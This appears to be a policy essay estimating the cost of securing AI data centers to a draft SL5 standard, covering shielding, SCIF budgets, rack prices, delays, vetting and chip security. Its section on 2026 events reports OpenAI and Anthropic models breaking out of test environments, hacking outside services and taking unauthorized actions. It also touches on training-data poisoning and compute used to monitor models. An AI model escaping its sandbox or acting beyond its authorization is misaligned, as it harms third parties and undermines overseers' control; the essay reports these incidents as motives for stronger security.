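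The number of people involved grows again if a developer wants to protect algorithmic insights, its knowledge of how to design and train better models. Researchers can reveal these insights in conversation, even if the model weights stay locked in a data center. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) sets out five security levels for protecting them. Some of the measures affect remote work, travel and communication, and some might need government support and years of preparation. The paper leaves each organization to weigh the value of an insight against the cost of protecting it.

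Thiergart and colleagues list AI research among the assets SL5 should protect. A developer worried about theft of algorithms as well as weights would need more secure offices, where soundproofing matters more than in a loud computing hall. Most of the added cost would probably come from vetting and lost productivity, which the security share excludes.

### Small sites for trained models

RAND's design for secure inference data centers would protect a much smaller area. Inference, or running a trained model, can take far fewer chips than training one. According to the MIRI Technical Governance Team, a modern server rack can hold more than two copies of even the largest frontier models in memory. Eight GB200 racks, with a little over 1 MW of IT load, could therefore serve a limited group of users from the 10-by-10-meter room in the shielding example.

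Because of its shape, the small room needs a third more shielding per square meter of floor than the 100-meter hall. But it needs only about 280 square meters of shielding per megawatt, compared with 850 for the hall at New Carlisle's overall density, because it contains little except racks and the support equipment stays outside the barrier.

RAND divides its secure site into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. It also relies on formal methods, which prove mathematically that critical components behave as designed. These components have to work correctly at a site of any size, so the engineering is largely a fixed cost. A developer with one small site would bear all of it, while a government that built 20 copies could spread it across them.

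A stripped-down design might also lower the costs that grow with a site. In their slides *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) start from the losses an owner wants to prevent, then remove every step and feature the site can do without. The result is a special-purpose data center with fixed software, no networking, tightly restricted deliveries and few staff on site. It has no network links to encrypt, and fewer visitors need escorts. In return, users have to accept delays and intermittent service. Comer and Young see limited upside in adding security controls to a general-purpose data center.

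If the developer trained the model in an ordinary data center, spies could have copied the weights there before the model reached the secure inference site, and they would have no reason to attack the secure site. The design safely reduces the covered fraction only if the training cluster is also secure, or if the owner mainly wants to protect what happens after training, such as a government's confidential questions and the model's answers.

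### Why training needs a large secure area

Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange gradients, the corrections to the model's weights. A full set contains one number for each weight, so it is about as large as the model. A developer can't easily split this work between two enclaves, because the limit on outgoing data is meant to block transfers of that size.

If two halves of a cluster exchange a full set of gradients every ten seconds, and the developer sets the data limit so that a copy of the model would take a year to leak, training would need roughly three million times the bandwidth the limit allows, since a year has about 32 million seconds. Exchanging gradients only once a day would still require 365 times the limit.

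Thiergart and colleagues therefore keep each Weight Enclave in a single facility and ban direct network connections between enclaves. Larger transfers must travel on encrypted physical media, such as drives carried by couriers. They speculate that a developer could, for example, use daily deliveries to combine gradients from several sites during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. But they acknowledge that training across distant sites might be infeasible under these rules.

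The minimum size of the enclave then depends on the largest training run the developer plans. At New Carlisle's density, a 600 MW run would occupy about ten average-sized buildings. Thiergart and colleagues don't define how large a facility can be. If an entire campus counts as one, the developer could connect the ten buildings with protected conduit and treat them as one enclave. If each building counts separately, a site like Abilene could train on only 103 of its 824 MW at a time under these rules.

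A developer also has to size its secure facility for its largest training run rather than its average one. When training ends, it may use the same racks for inference or experiments that need less protection, but it has already built the walls and shielded the racks. It could save money by keeping its largest runs smaller, though that might mean a slower or less capable model. Inference is easier than training to divide among enclaves, because each enclave can hold its own copy of the weights and answer requests independently. But each extra enclave needs its own entrances, alarms and cleared staff, and adds another place from which the weights could be stolen.

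## The share calculated for a one-gigawatt cluster

Building a one-gigawatt AI cluster to something like the draft SL5 standard might add about $2.4 billion to a $38 billion project, a security share of about 6 percent. The share ranges from about 2 percent under favorable assumptions to almost 19 percent under unfavorable ones. The price of a shielded rack is the most important unknown. Within the ranges tested here, it is the only input that could by itself raise the central estimate above 10 percent.

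The security share depends on the increment, which is the sum of three costs:

*Secure-facility increment = (covered floor area × added cost per square foot) + (shielded racks × price per rack) + fixed site costs*

### A first estimate from the Army model

The simplest calculation assumes that every square foot is secured and leaves out the racks and site costs. For a large shielded facility in the United States, the construction and supervision factors in the USACE model add up to between 2.3 and 2.7. Multiplying that total by the model's 2012 office price of $252.40 per square foot and by the 3.8 million square feet estimated from Amazon's New Carlisle site gives $2.2 billion to $2.6 billion in 2012 prices.

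Turner Construction's *Turner Building Cost Index* (2026) can bring those prices up to date. It tracks US building costs using labor rates, productivity, material prices and competition among contractors. The index reached 1552 in the second quarter of 2026, up from an average of 830 in 2012 (Turner Construction, *Turner Building Cost Index*, 2025), so prices have risen by a factor of 1.87. At 2026 prices, the increment is $4.1 billion to $4.8 billion, or 10 to 11 percent of total spending.

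That is slightly too high even by the model's own assumptions, because the $252.40 per square foot was the price for a space of only 7,500 square feet. Adjusting that 2012 price with the index gives $472, and the Department of Defense's discount for large buildings would lower it to about $434. The department's 2026 example gives $463 for a large office. The two methods differ by 7 percent, and the calculations below use $463 because it needs no adjustment from 2012.

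### What secure government buildings cost

A larger doubt concerns the Army's factors, which USACE meant only for early budget requests. Budgets for real SCIF buildings provide a check. The NSA has been replacing its headquarters at Fort Meade, Maryland, with a series of very large office and operations buildings. Three of its budget documents give prices:

- The National Security Agency's *FY 2021 Military Construction, Defense-Wide* (2020) covers Building 3, which must contain a SCIF and have TEMPEST protection.
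- The National Security Agency's *FY 2024 Military Construction, Defense-Wide* (2023) covers Building 4 and a records center, both built entirely to SCIF standards.
- The National Security Agency's *FY 2026 Military Construction, Defense-Wide* (2025) covers Building 5, also built entirely to SCIF standards.

The Defense Security Service's *FY 2012 Military Construction Project Data* (2011) describes a smaller example, a headquarters extension at Quantico, Virginia, where SCIF space takes up about 75 percent of the floor area.

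The table converts each price with Turner's index, assuming the budget used prices expected midway through construction. It then subtracts the price of an ordinary military office, which is $463 per square foot for the three largest buildings and $503 for the two smaller ones.

| Building | Floor area (sq ft) | Budget price per sq ft | In 2026 prices | Excess over an ordinary office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
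| Quantico extension | 40,000 | $433 | $746 | $243 |
| NSA Building 3 | 952,066 | $541 | $700 | $237 |
| NSA Building 4 | 857,335 | $573 | $624 | $161 |
| NSA records center offices | 57,709 | $681 | $742 | $239 |
| NSA Building 5 | 760,000 | $751 | $751 | $288 |

Every excess is below the Army model's $324 per square foot for a large unshielded SCIF, and less than half its $648 for a shielded one. The records center offices are the best comparison because they belong to the same military building category as the office whose price the Army model multiplies. For offices of their size, the model predicts $352 per square foot without shielding, but the budget shows $239.

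The difference is even greater for supervision. The NSA's forms list "special costs," which cover clearances for the builders and time lost to escorts. These come to $13 per square foot for Building 5 ($10 million in total) and $18 per square foot for Building 4. The Army model allows at least $370 per square foot for a large unshielded building, or $139 without its threat factor.

The Army model may therefore overstate the cost of a large secure building by a wide margin. But the NSA's budgets are also incomplete. They don't specify Building 3's TEMPEST protection, and an agency with a large guarded campus might need little shielding. The NSA may also pay for construction surveillance from its operating budget, as Navy commands normally do. Another $193.5 million for Building 5, or $255 per square foot, comes from other budgets and pays for furniture, security, IT and audiovisual equipment,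 with no breakdown.

Some of the excess is unrelated to secrecy, since these buildings also have raised floors and backup power. Even the $27.9 million line item for force protection at Building 5 covers measures to keep the building standing after an explosion, as well as alarms and access control.

With the force protection and special costs included, Building 5 costs $801 per square foot, about $340 more than an ordinary office. That difference would be about $590 if all the separately funded equipment were for security. The Army model gives $1,064 to $1,250 per square foot for a shielded building with at least the model's lowest level of construction surveillance.

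Unusually, the Quantico budget prices one security system separately. It lists $1 million for access control and intrusion detection, or $25 per square foot of the extension. Alarms and card readers are evidently a small part of the cost of a secure building.

### Low, central and high cases

The three cases below all start from an ordinary cluster costing $38 billion.

| | Low | Central | High | Basis |
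|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered floor area (sq ft) | 1.9 million | 1.9 million | 3.8 million | New Carlisle's floor area; assumes halls fill half of it |
| Added cost per sq ft | $340 | $833 | $1,250 | NSA Building 5 (low); Army model without its threat factor (central) and with the highest one (high) |
| Secure construction | $0.65 billion | $1.58 billion | $4.75 billion | Area × cost |
| Racks with their own shielding | 7,000 | 7,000 | 7,000 | Power draw of a GB200 rack |
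| Price per shielded rack | $20,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 | Assumption |
| Rack shielding | $0.14 billion | $0.70 billion | $3.50 billion | Racks × price |
| Fixed site costs | $0.05 billion | $0.10 billion | $0.50 billion | Assumption |
| **Secure-facility increment** | **$0.84 billion** | **$2.38 billion** | **$8.75 billion** | Sum |
| **Security share** | **2.2%** | **5.9%** | **18.7%** | Increment ÷ total |

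The low case assumes that the final SL5 standard is more lenient than the draft. The developer pays the same premium per square foot as the NSA did for Building 5 and puts light enclosures around the racks for $20,000 per rack. That is just above the top of the MIRI Technical Governance Team's range, which works out to about $19,000 per rack. These enclosures wouldn't meet the NSA's 100 dB specification, so the low case doesn't estimate the cost of meeting the current draft.

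The central case follows the draft more closely. The developer shields the computing halls and every rack, but leaves transformers, chillers and offices outside the Red Zone. The $833 per square foot is the Army model's price for shielded construction and supervision. It excludes the model's threat factor, which covers the cost of surveillance of the builders. Navy projects in the United States normally don't require that surveillance. Adding the factor at its lowest level would raise the price to $1,064 per square foot and the share to 6.9 percent. Even $833 is well above what the NSA budgets suggest, which leaves some room for better shielding than the NSA buildings may have. The rack price of $100,000 is a round number not based on a quotation.

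In the high case, the developer secures the whole building, monitors the builders as closely as the Army model allows, and pays $500,000 for each shielded rack. Costs could still be higher, because New Carlisle's layout could imply as much as 4.4 million square feet per gigawatt, and a manufacturer could charge more for the racks, which have not been designed yet.

The NSA's Utah Data Center, a classified site designed for 65 MW, gives some support to the assumption that halls fill half the building. HigherGov's *Utah Data Center*, a copy of the construction solicitation, describes about one million square feet of building, of which only 100,000 is data hall. At that density, a gigawatt would need about 1.5 million square feet of hall. Racks now draw far more power than they did when the NSA planned the site, so 1.9 million is probably a high estimate.

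The NSA's Utah data center also provides a basis for estimating the fixed costs. Schneier (2009), in *NSA Building Massive Data Center in Utah*, quotes a news report that lists $6.8 million for perimeter fencing and $9.3 million for a vehicle inspection facility. Doubling the sum to allow for inflation gives about $32 million, less than a third of the $100 million in the central case. The rest of the $100 million would pay for design, a control room and links between buildings.

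### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their central values. The last column gives the value each input would need for the share to reach 10 percent. Reaching that share requires an increment of $4.2 billion.

| Input | Central value | Lower value | Higher value | Value for a 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered floor area (sq ft) | 1.9 million | 1.5 million: 5.1% | 3.8 million: 9.4% | 4.1 million |
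| Added cost per sq ft | $833 | $340: 3.7% | $1,250: 7.7% | $1,800 |
| Price per shielded rack | $100,000 | $20,000: 4.6% | $500,000: 12.0% | $363,000 |
| Fixed site costs | $100 million | $50 million: 5.8% | $500 million: 6.8% | $1.9 billion |
| Cost of the ordinary cluster | $38 billion | $35 billion: 6.4% | $60 billion: 3.8% | $21 billion |

The range for the cluster's cost comes from *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, which gives Bernstein's estimate of $35 billion per gigawatt and Nvidia's of $50 billion to $60 billion. Bernstein thinks Nvidia is anticipating later, more expensive chips. The choice of estimate changes the share by less than three percentage points.

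Securing the whole floor would bring the share to nearly 10 percent, or to 10.5 percent if the floor were 4.4 million square feet instead of 3.8 million. For the added cost per square foot alone to bring the share to 10 percent, it would have to more than double, to a level well above anything in the Army model or the NSA's budgets.

Two moderately bad outcomes together can also push the share above 10 percent. If the developer had to secure all 3.8 million square feet at $1,250 per square foot, the share would be 12.7 percent even with racks at $100,000 each. A strict official who brought the cooling plant inside the Red Zone would probably also insist on close supervision and the full NSA specification for racks, so the high case is more likely than it would be if the costs varied independently.

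The share would be lower if the developer secured only part of the cluster. Securing only the halls for a 600 MW training run, with about 1.1 million square feet and 4,200 racks, would add $1.4 billion, or 3.6 percent of spending on the full gigawatt.

Construction budgets also tend to grow. The total authorized for Building 5 rose 9 percent, from $885 million to $965 million. The budget for the NSA's records center and the operations building next to it rose 20 percent, from $299 million to $359 million. In the central case, a 20 percent overrun on secure construction would raise the share from 5.9 to 6.6 percent.

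The biggest omission is the cost of bringing power and cooling through the shielding. The Army's cost factors are based on offices and don't account for connections on this scale. No published price covers these connections or the power conditioning.

The missing equipment would have to cost another $1.8 billion, or 15 percent of the price of the ordinary building, to raise the central case to 10 percent and change the answer. If all of that were spent on the cluster's roughly 250 main power feeds, it would be about $7 million per feed. A custom filter for thousands of amperes could be expensive, but $7 million seems high for a 4 MW feed, since the ordinary building's entire power infrastructure costs about $10 million for the same capacity.

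### The break-even price of a shielded rack

Since there is no reliable price for a rack built to NSA 94-106, a more useful figure may be the price at which shielded racks add 1 percent to capital spending:

*Break-even price = 1% of capital spending ÷ number of racks = $380 million ÷ 7,000 ≈ $54,000*

A developer can compare a quotation with this figure. A rack enclosure costing $108,000 would add about 2 percent, and one costing $270,000 would add about 5 percent.

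The $54,000 has to cover the enclosure, its door, the filters, the coolant fittings and the tests. If each rack has eight power cables, as the MIRI Technical Governance Team counts, spending all of it on filters would allow almost $6,800 per cable. The $54,000 is nearly three times the top of that team's price range for lighter enclosures, but only 1.4 percent of the cost of a GB200 rack with its networking and storage.

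Other cost estimates give similar or higher break-even prices. Bernstein puts the full cost of a GB200 rack at $5.9 million, with $3.4 million for computing hardware and $2.5 million for physical infrastructure. The break-even price is one percent of that, or $59,000 per rack. For the next generation of chips, Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports about 3,557 racks in a one-gigawatt site. The break-even price rises to about $132,000 per rack because the cluster costs more and has half as many racks.

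That increase may not reduce shielding's share of the cluster's cost, because enclosures for more powerful racks will probably cost more too. The share would fall only if the price of an enclosure rose by less than a factor of about 2.4.

### The increment beside the building alone

The central increment of $2.38 billion is proportionally far larger when chips are excluded. An ordinary building costs $12 billion, including land and power and cooling equipment. The increment raises that cost by 20 percent in the central case, 7 percent in the low case and 73 percent in the high case. At the lower US construction cost in ChinaTalk, $10 million per megawatt, the central increase is 24 percent.

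The percentage is higher still when measured against the shell and site works alone. In the central case, ordinary shell and site works cost about $2 billion, and secure construction and site costs add about $1.7 billion. Security therefore nearly doubles the cost of this part of the project, though it accounts for 6 percent of the project's total cost.

Many AI developers rent their data centers and install their own chips. For their landlords, security costs should be compared with the cost of the building alone. The landlord would pay for the walls and hall shielding, and the tenant would probably buy the shielded racks. This split would raise the landlord's costs by 14 percent. The landlord would want a higher rent or a long lease in return, especially if few other tenants needed a shielded hall.

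### Government computing sites

The Utah Data Center should be a good test because it is a large classified computing site with a public budget. The National Security Agency's *Groundbreaking Ceremony Held for $1.2 Billion Utah Data Center* (2011) gives its area as one million square feet. At the solicitation's 65 MW, the $1.2 billion price works out to $18.5 million per megawatt, or about $35 million after conversion from 2012 prices. That is almost three times Epoch AI's figure for an ordinary AI building.

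Security would account for about 37 percent of spending on a modern cluster if it explained the whole difference between the two sites, but their buildings are also very different. Utah has about 15,400 square feet per megawatt, four times as much as New Carlisle, and 90 percent of its floor is technical support and administrative space. Utah cost about $2,240 per square foot in current prices, compared with $3,200 for an ordinary AI data center. It therefore looks nearly three times as expensive per megawatt but 30 percent cheaper per square foot.

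The budget also changed. According to Data Center Dynamics, the NSA originally planned two phases costing about $800 million each. The first would supply 30 MW, along with enough infrastructure for the eventual 65 MW. Together, the two phases would have cost about $1.6 billion, about a third more than the NSA's figure at the groundbreaking.

*NSA Military Construction, Utah Datacenter FY 2010 Budget Estimates* reproduces the project description from the original request. The security measures include perimeter protection, access control and two visitor centers, one for staff and one for construction workers. The description also calls for physical and technical security at the construction site, but that security is funded from a total that also covers generators, chillers, water systems and pollution controls.

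The only NSA security items with published prices are the fence and the vehicle inspection facility. Together they cost $16.1 million, or 1.3 percent of $1.2 billion. That is within the 1 to 1.5 percent that the Security Industry Association (2025) gives as the traditional allowance for physical security at ordinary data centers. Any spending on secure walls, shielding and supervision is included in the rest of the budget and not listed separately.

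Two other NSA projects are no more useful for estimating the cost of security. TechSpot's *NSA wants to build $896.5 million supercomputing center* describes a High Performance Computing Center at Fort Meade, priced at $895.6 million in the article's text. It mentions security as a design goal but gives no separate cost for it. In its 2026 budget request, the NSA also asked for money to buy a campus in San Antonio that it already rents, which has a data center, offices, a warehouse and about 100 acres of land. The purchase price before contingency and overheads is $447 million, or $469 per square foot, which is close to the price of a new ordinary office. Because this is the price of used buildings and their land, it is of little help in estimating what the secure construction originally cost.

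Amazon's expansion for the US government is much closer in size and technology to a frontier cluster. Amazon plans to spend up to $50 billion on almost 1.3 GW of AI and supercomputing capacity, with construction starting in 2026. The capacity will serve its Top Secret and Secret regions as well as GovCloud, its region for less sensitive government work.

The announced figures work out to about $38.5 billion per gigawatt, almost the same as Epoch AI's $38 billion for an ordinary site. Amazon doesn't say whether the 1.3 GW refers to IT load or total facility power. If it is IT load, only $0.5 billion per gigawatt is left for security, a share of about 1 percent. If it is total power and the facility draws 1.2 times its IT load, the cost rises to $46 billion per gigawatt of IT load, and security could account for almost 18 percent. These two shares span nearly the whole range between the low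 and high cases.

Several other things could explain the price. Amazon designs some of its own AI chips, which may cost it less than Nvidia's, and "up to $50 billion" is a maximum rather than a budget. The announcement also doesn't break down the spending by region, so a few expensive Top Secret halls could have little effect on the average across the three regions.

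## Whether a small share means money is not the binding constraint

A developer that can raise $38 billion for a one-gigawatt cluster can probably raise another $2.4 billion to house it securely, so the price of walls and shielding probably isn't what keeps AI companies from SL5. Cost may still be an obstacle, because a company that can afford security may have too little reason to spend the money.

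The binding constraint is the only limit that would bring more security if loosened. If a developer lacks vetted staff, for example, spending an extra $1 billion on construction would not improve security until the developer finds them.

### The argument and its premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. The secure-facility increment is a small share of a cluster's capital spending, about 6 percent in the central case.
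2. A developer that can finance the cluster can also finance the increment.
3. So if developers don't build to SL5, something other than money is stopping them.

The claim that money is not the binding constraint is an inference from the cost figures, and nobody seems to have published it in this form. The closest source is *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, by the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. He writes that security is expensive for AI companies mainly because it slows them down, and "not so much in terms of direct costs." He is discussing security measures in general and gives no figures for buildings.

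The first premise holds for buildings but perhaps not for SL5 as a whole. Jeffrey Ladish, in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), guessed that SL5 would take about a third of the total budget of an AI company or division, though he said his estimate wasn't well calibrated. Ladish worked on security at Anthropic and now runs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities.

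His guess and the 6 percent figure can both be right. A one-gigawatt cluster costs about $8.5 billion a year to own and run. If security were a third of the total cost, it would add $4.25 billion a year. The central increment of $2.38 billion, spread over the life of a building, is about $310 million a year, or 7 percent of that $4.25 billion. Staff, software, research and lost time would have to account for the rest.

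The second premise is safer, although money spent on shielding can't be spent on chips. At $38 million per megawatt, the central increment would pay for another 63 MW of ordinary cluster, so a developer that builds securely gets about 6 percent less computing for the same money. That is a modest handicap in a fast-growing industry. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, cites Epoch AI's finding that the cost of training a frontier model has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year since 2020. At that rate, the cost rises 6 percent in less than three weeks.

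The handicap may be even smaller. The same paper describes "harder constraints" beyond capital, including scarce researchers and power and cooling equipment that takes years to obtain. If the power supply limits how many chips a site can run, spending money on shielding doesn't reduce that number.

The weakest part of the argument is the step from its premises to the conclusion that money is not the binding constraint. Several constraints can apply at once, and money can ease some of them. Higher pay draws more contractors into shielding work, and an early order gives a chip designer a reason to add security features. A developer might also have the money, builders and staff and still decide that SL5 isn't worth the cost.

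### What a month of delay costs

Delay is expensive because chips lose value as newer ones appear, whether or not anyone uses them. Epoch AI's yearly cost of $8.5 million per megawatt gives a rough price for a one-gigawatt site:

*Cost of one month = $8.5 million × 1,000 MW ÷ 12 ≈ $0.7 billion*

This is an upper estimate of the cost of an idle cluster because it includes about $0.6 billion a year for electricity, most of which an idle cluster wouldn't buy. Excluding electricity, an idle month costs about $660 million.

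A developer that expects the delay may also be able to postpone delivery of its chips. Only the building would then stand idle, at a cost of about $130 million a month. The table shows how long a delay would have to last to cost as much as the secure-facility increment.

| What stands idle | Cost per month | Low increment ($0.84 billion) | Central increment ($2.38 billion) | High increment ($8.75 billion) |
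|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole cluster, full yearly cost | $708 million | 1.2 months | 3.4 months | 12.4 months |
| Whole cluster, without electricity | $658 million | 1.3 months | 3.6 months | 13.3 months |
| Building only | $130 million | 6.5 months | 18 months | 67 months |

In the central case, leaving a full cluster idle for three and a half months costs about as much as all the secure construction. A developer should therefore worry more about a late inspection than about a 20 percent overrun on shielding, at least once the chips have arrived.

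Forgone revenue is a separate loss, and it could be larger. Only the profit that the cluster would have earned adds to the figures in the table, because the rest of the revenue would have had to cover those same costs. A delay in research can also make a company lose its lead over a rival, which is even harder to value in money.

### Construction time and specialist builders

Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, described the obstacles to SL5 in her May 2025 talk *Security*. She said that government clearances take too long, that many of the industry's technical staff aren't US citizens, and that dividing information into small compartments would reduce productivity too much. She also said that there was no time to bring supply chains back to the United States and that engineers wouldn't move to the desert to be near their data centers. She did not list the price of secure buildings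 as an obstacle.

She thought the work had to happen within one or two years and that the industry was already about three years late. The Task Force has since aimed to let a developer switch on SL5 within six months of deciding to, which is possible only if the developer's secure halls already exist. If an ordinary US site takes 18 to 30 months, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate, one approved in January 2027 would open between July 2028 and July 2029, leaving little slack before the Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029.

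Secure construction also restricts decisions that developers make long before construction begins. The Security Industry Association (2026) advises data center owners to involve security staff before they buy land or sign a lease, because they may otherwise need "cost prohibitive" measures to make up for a poor location. IAPS also considers it simpler and cheaper to include security features from the start than to add them to a finished data center.

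Specialist builders are scarce, and government contractors upgrading their own SCIFs are competing for them. Paying more can help a single developer a great deal. A developer could pay double the central case's $1.58 billion for secure construction and still come out ahead if that saved two and a half months of idle time. But if every developer bid this way, prices would rise well before anyone had trained more specialists, and the shortage would still limit the industry as a whole, though not the highest bidder.

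### Who approves the building

Government accreditation could cause the most expensive delay. The wait for a SCIF is usually at least 12 months, and leaving a finished cluster idle for that long would cost about $7.9 billion, more than three times the central increment.

Thiergart and colleagues avoid this queue by letting a company's own security officer approve the building, so nobody outside the company has to agree that it is secure. The officer's employer would be losing more than $20 million a day while the chips sat idle, so the officer would be under pressure to approve a building with a leaking seam or an unfinished alarm.

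Independent audits would cost little compared with delays to a cluster. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) roughly estimates that the most basic audit of an AI company's safety and security practices would cost $300,000 to $600,000. The two most demanding levels, which include continuous access and specialized technical checks, would cost several million dollars a year. An idle one-gigawatt cluster loses about $900,000 an hour, so a $5 million audit would cost less than six hours of delay.

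These prices are highly uncertain, and they don't cover testing a building's shielding. It is also unclear whether a private auditor could judge SL5 at all. Ladish argues that companies normally test their defenses by hiring people to break in, but these testers are less skilled than the best state attackers and can't legally plant spies among the staff. He thinks an accurate test needs expertise that only governments have. If he is right, outside checks would be limited by government cooperation, which a company can't simply buy.

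### Vetted staff

A company can check public records, interview references and ask job applicants to consent to an investigation, but it can't search intelligence files. Thiergart and colleagues therefore base their vetting on a private version of the form that applicants for US clearances fill out. They acknowledge that private vetting has inherent limits, and they leave open whether it is good enough for SL5 or whether companies need government help through classified contracts, information sharing or new legal authority.

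Requiring real clearances for everyone wouldn't solve the problem. Brundage considers that unworkable because so many non-citizens are critical to American AI companies. He adds that extreme measures could, in some cases, destroy the advantage they were meant to protect. Thiergart wants a new system that would let people from other countries qualify.

In a plan for IFP, Sella Nevo proposes that US agencies develop screening for AI staff with sensitive access. He thinks this may require changes to employment law and cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent. Congress could pass such changes without spending much money, but a developer couldn't obtain them by raising its security budget.

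The draft SL5 standard allows secure remote offices in cities such as San Francisco, which partly addresses the objection that engineers won't move to the desert. The developer would have to pay for the office, but it wouldn't have to persuade the engineers who work there to move. Only people who work on the machines would need to live near the site, and they would still need vetting.

### Security features missing from chips

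A developer with an unlimited construction budget still couldn't buy everything in the draft standard. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that protect a model even when an attacker controls the server around them or physically tampers with the hardware. Each chip would store its own keys, control access to its own memory, and run only approved code.

Existing chips do some of this, but on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory protection and code checks depend on a secure area inside a separate processor, according to the draft. Manufacturers' security promises also exclude physical attacks. Brundage reports that the available technology for processing encrypted models doesn't scale to full-size weights and that nobody has tested it enough to trust it against serious attackers.

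Designers have to include these features before tapeout, when they send the finished design to the factory. The features take years to develop, so an AI developer needs to negotiate with the chipmaker while the chip is still being planned. Large orders probably help in those negotiations, but the developer can't pay to have missing circuits added to chips that are already installed.

Thiergart and colleagues mention one way around the chipmaker. A developer could let its clusters run only software routines that it has already checked and found unable to leak data, alone or in combination. That would slow researchers' work by making it harder for them to try new code.

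Screening training data is another gap, and a harder one to close. An attacker can hide malicious content in the data that a company collects for training, and the draft standard requires companies to screen for it. According to the standard, no available method works reliably against skilled attackers. It calls for companies to fund research, but the money wouldn't guarantee a solution by 2028.

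### Slower research

Secure construction costs about $310 million a year in the central case, or 3.6 percent of the cluster's yearly cost. If security rules reduced the cluster's useful output by more than 3.6 percent, equivalent to about 13 days of work a year, the lost output would cost more than the construction.

Security rules could easily have that effect. Brundage explains that restricting access to weights makes it harder for some employees to contribute, and that compartmentalization leaves fewer people to notice a problem or suggest a solution. He says a company couldn't accept measures that slowed its research by half or drove its researchers to a competitor. He thinks most single measures do far less damage, but that introducing all of them at once would be very disruptive.

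Computing power spent on monitoring is easier to measure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that checking the company's models for dangerous behavior uses roughly 20 percent as much computing as the work being checked. If 500 MW of a one-gigawatt cluster ran models under this kind of monitoring, the checks would take another 100 MW, worth about $850 million a year. That is almost three times the yearly cost of secure construction, although the monitoring is mainly for detecting misbehaving models rather than foreign spies.

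These losses might shrink with better design. Like Nevo, Brundage thinks few employees need direct access to the weights, so a data center can let questions and answers through while blocking the weights. Comer and Young also concluded from their design exercise that engineers can balance security and usability. But their design only runs finished models, and research is much less predictable.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic gave up in 2026

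Events in 2026 offered a rare look at what leading developers will sacrifice for security. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI also suspected that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might be able to break into well-protected systems without human help. On August 7, the company told Axios that it was pausing internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

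OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer and restarted it on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research," but it didn't publish an amount.

Anthropic had started earlier, in April, when it decided that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defenses. It put security ahead of other work, including research where necessary. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new features. Some researchers also left model training to work on safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes these changes. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work,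 and most had done so by early summer.

Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks over the summer, after learning that its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. The company wanted time to add live monitoring and strengthen the barriers around its tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

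Both companies gave up time and skilled labor, and neither said it lacked money. The direct costs were probably modest for companies of this size. If each of Anthropic's 150 engineers cost $1 million a year, three months of their work would cost about $38 million. Leaving a gigawatt of computing completely idle for two weeks would cost about $300 million excluding electricity, or an eighth of the central increment. OpenAI may have lost much less computing than that, because it kept running smaller experiments and could use the chips for other work. Fortune (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products continued.

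This evidence fits the view that time and staff are scarcer than money, but we can't infer much from it about buildings. The companies were mostly improving software barriers and monitoring, and a SCIF wouldn't have stopped a model with an open internet connection. OpenAI also acted after a public and embarrassing failure, and a company may make sacrifices then that it wouldn't make to prevent a theft that might go undiscovered.

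Later reporting suggests that these efforts left both companies far from SL5. In December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The Financial Times cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters couldn't verify the story.

If the report is accurate, it weakens the case that construction costs are limiting these companies' security. It would mean that they have not reached a security level that, according to RAND, requires no shielded rooms and takes at most a year to achieve. Cheaper shielding would not help them reach that level, but a stronger incentive to spend on security might.

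### Why companies may still spend too little

A company that loses its model weights suffers only part of the harm. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a hidden flaw in an AI system for use in wartime. The company's profits wouldn't fall in peacetime, so it has little commercial reason to pay for prevention. IAPS expects private firms to underinvest in security because they don't bear the damage to national security or to their competitors. Brundage adds that the public may never learn of a theft, in which case the company may not lose customers.

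Money can be the binding constraint even when the secure building is a small share of cluster spending. Suppose that stolen weights would do $50 billion of damage, including $5 billion to the company, and that a secure building lowers the chance of theft by 20 percentage points. The building would then prevent $10 billion of expected damage, but only $1 billion of that would be the company's. A company that counted only its own losses would not spend more than $1 billion on the building, even if a higher cost were still a small share of its cluster spending.

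| | Damage from theft | Expected saving | Cost of secure construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the company | $5 billion | $1 billion | $2.38 billion |
| To everyone | $50 billion | $10 billion | $2.38 billion |

The building is an excellent investment for society but a poor one for the company. A subsidy of about $1.4 billion would be enough to change the company's decision. Money is therefore the binding constraint, because more of it would bring more security. The 6 percent share is the same in both rows and doesn't help the company decide.

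Competition makes the problem worse. AI Lab Watch, a blog that follows AI companies' safety practices, argues that a company adopting SL5 alone would become less competitive, mainly because SL5 would slow its development. Companies also can't easily prove how secure they are, so each has reason to suspect that the others are doing less than they should. The blog quotes safety policies then in force at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that allowed weaker safeguards if rivals didn't adopt similar ones. Ladish calls this a tragedy of the commons and doubts that market incentives alone will get companies to SL5.

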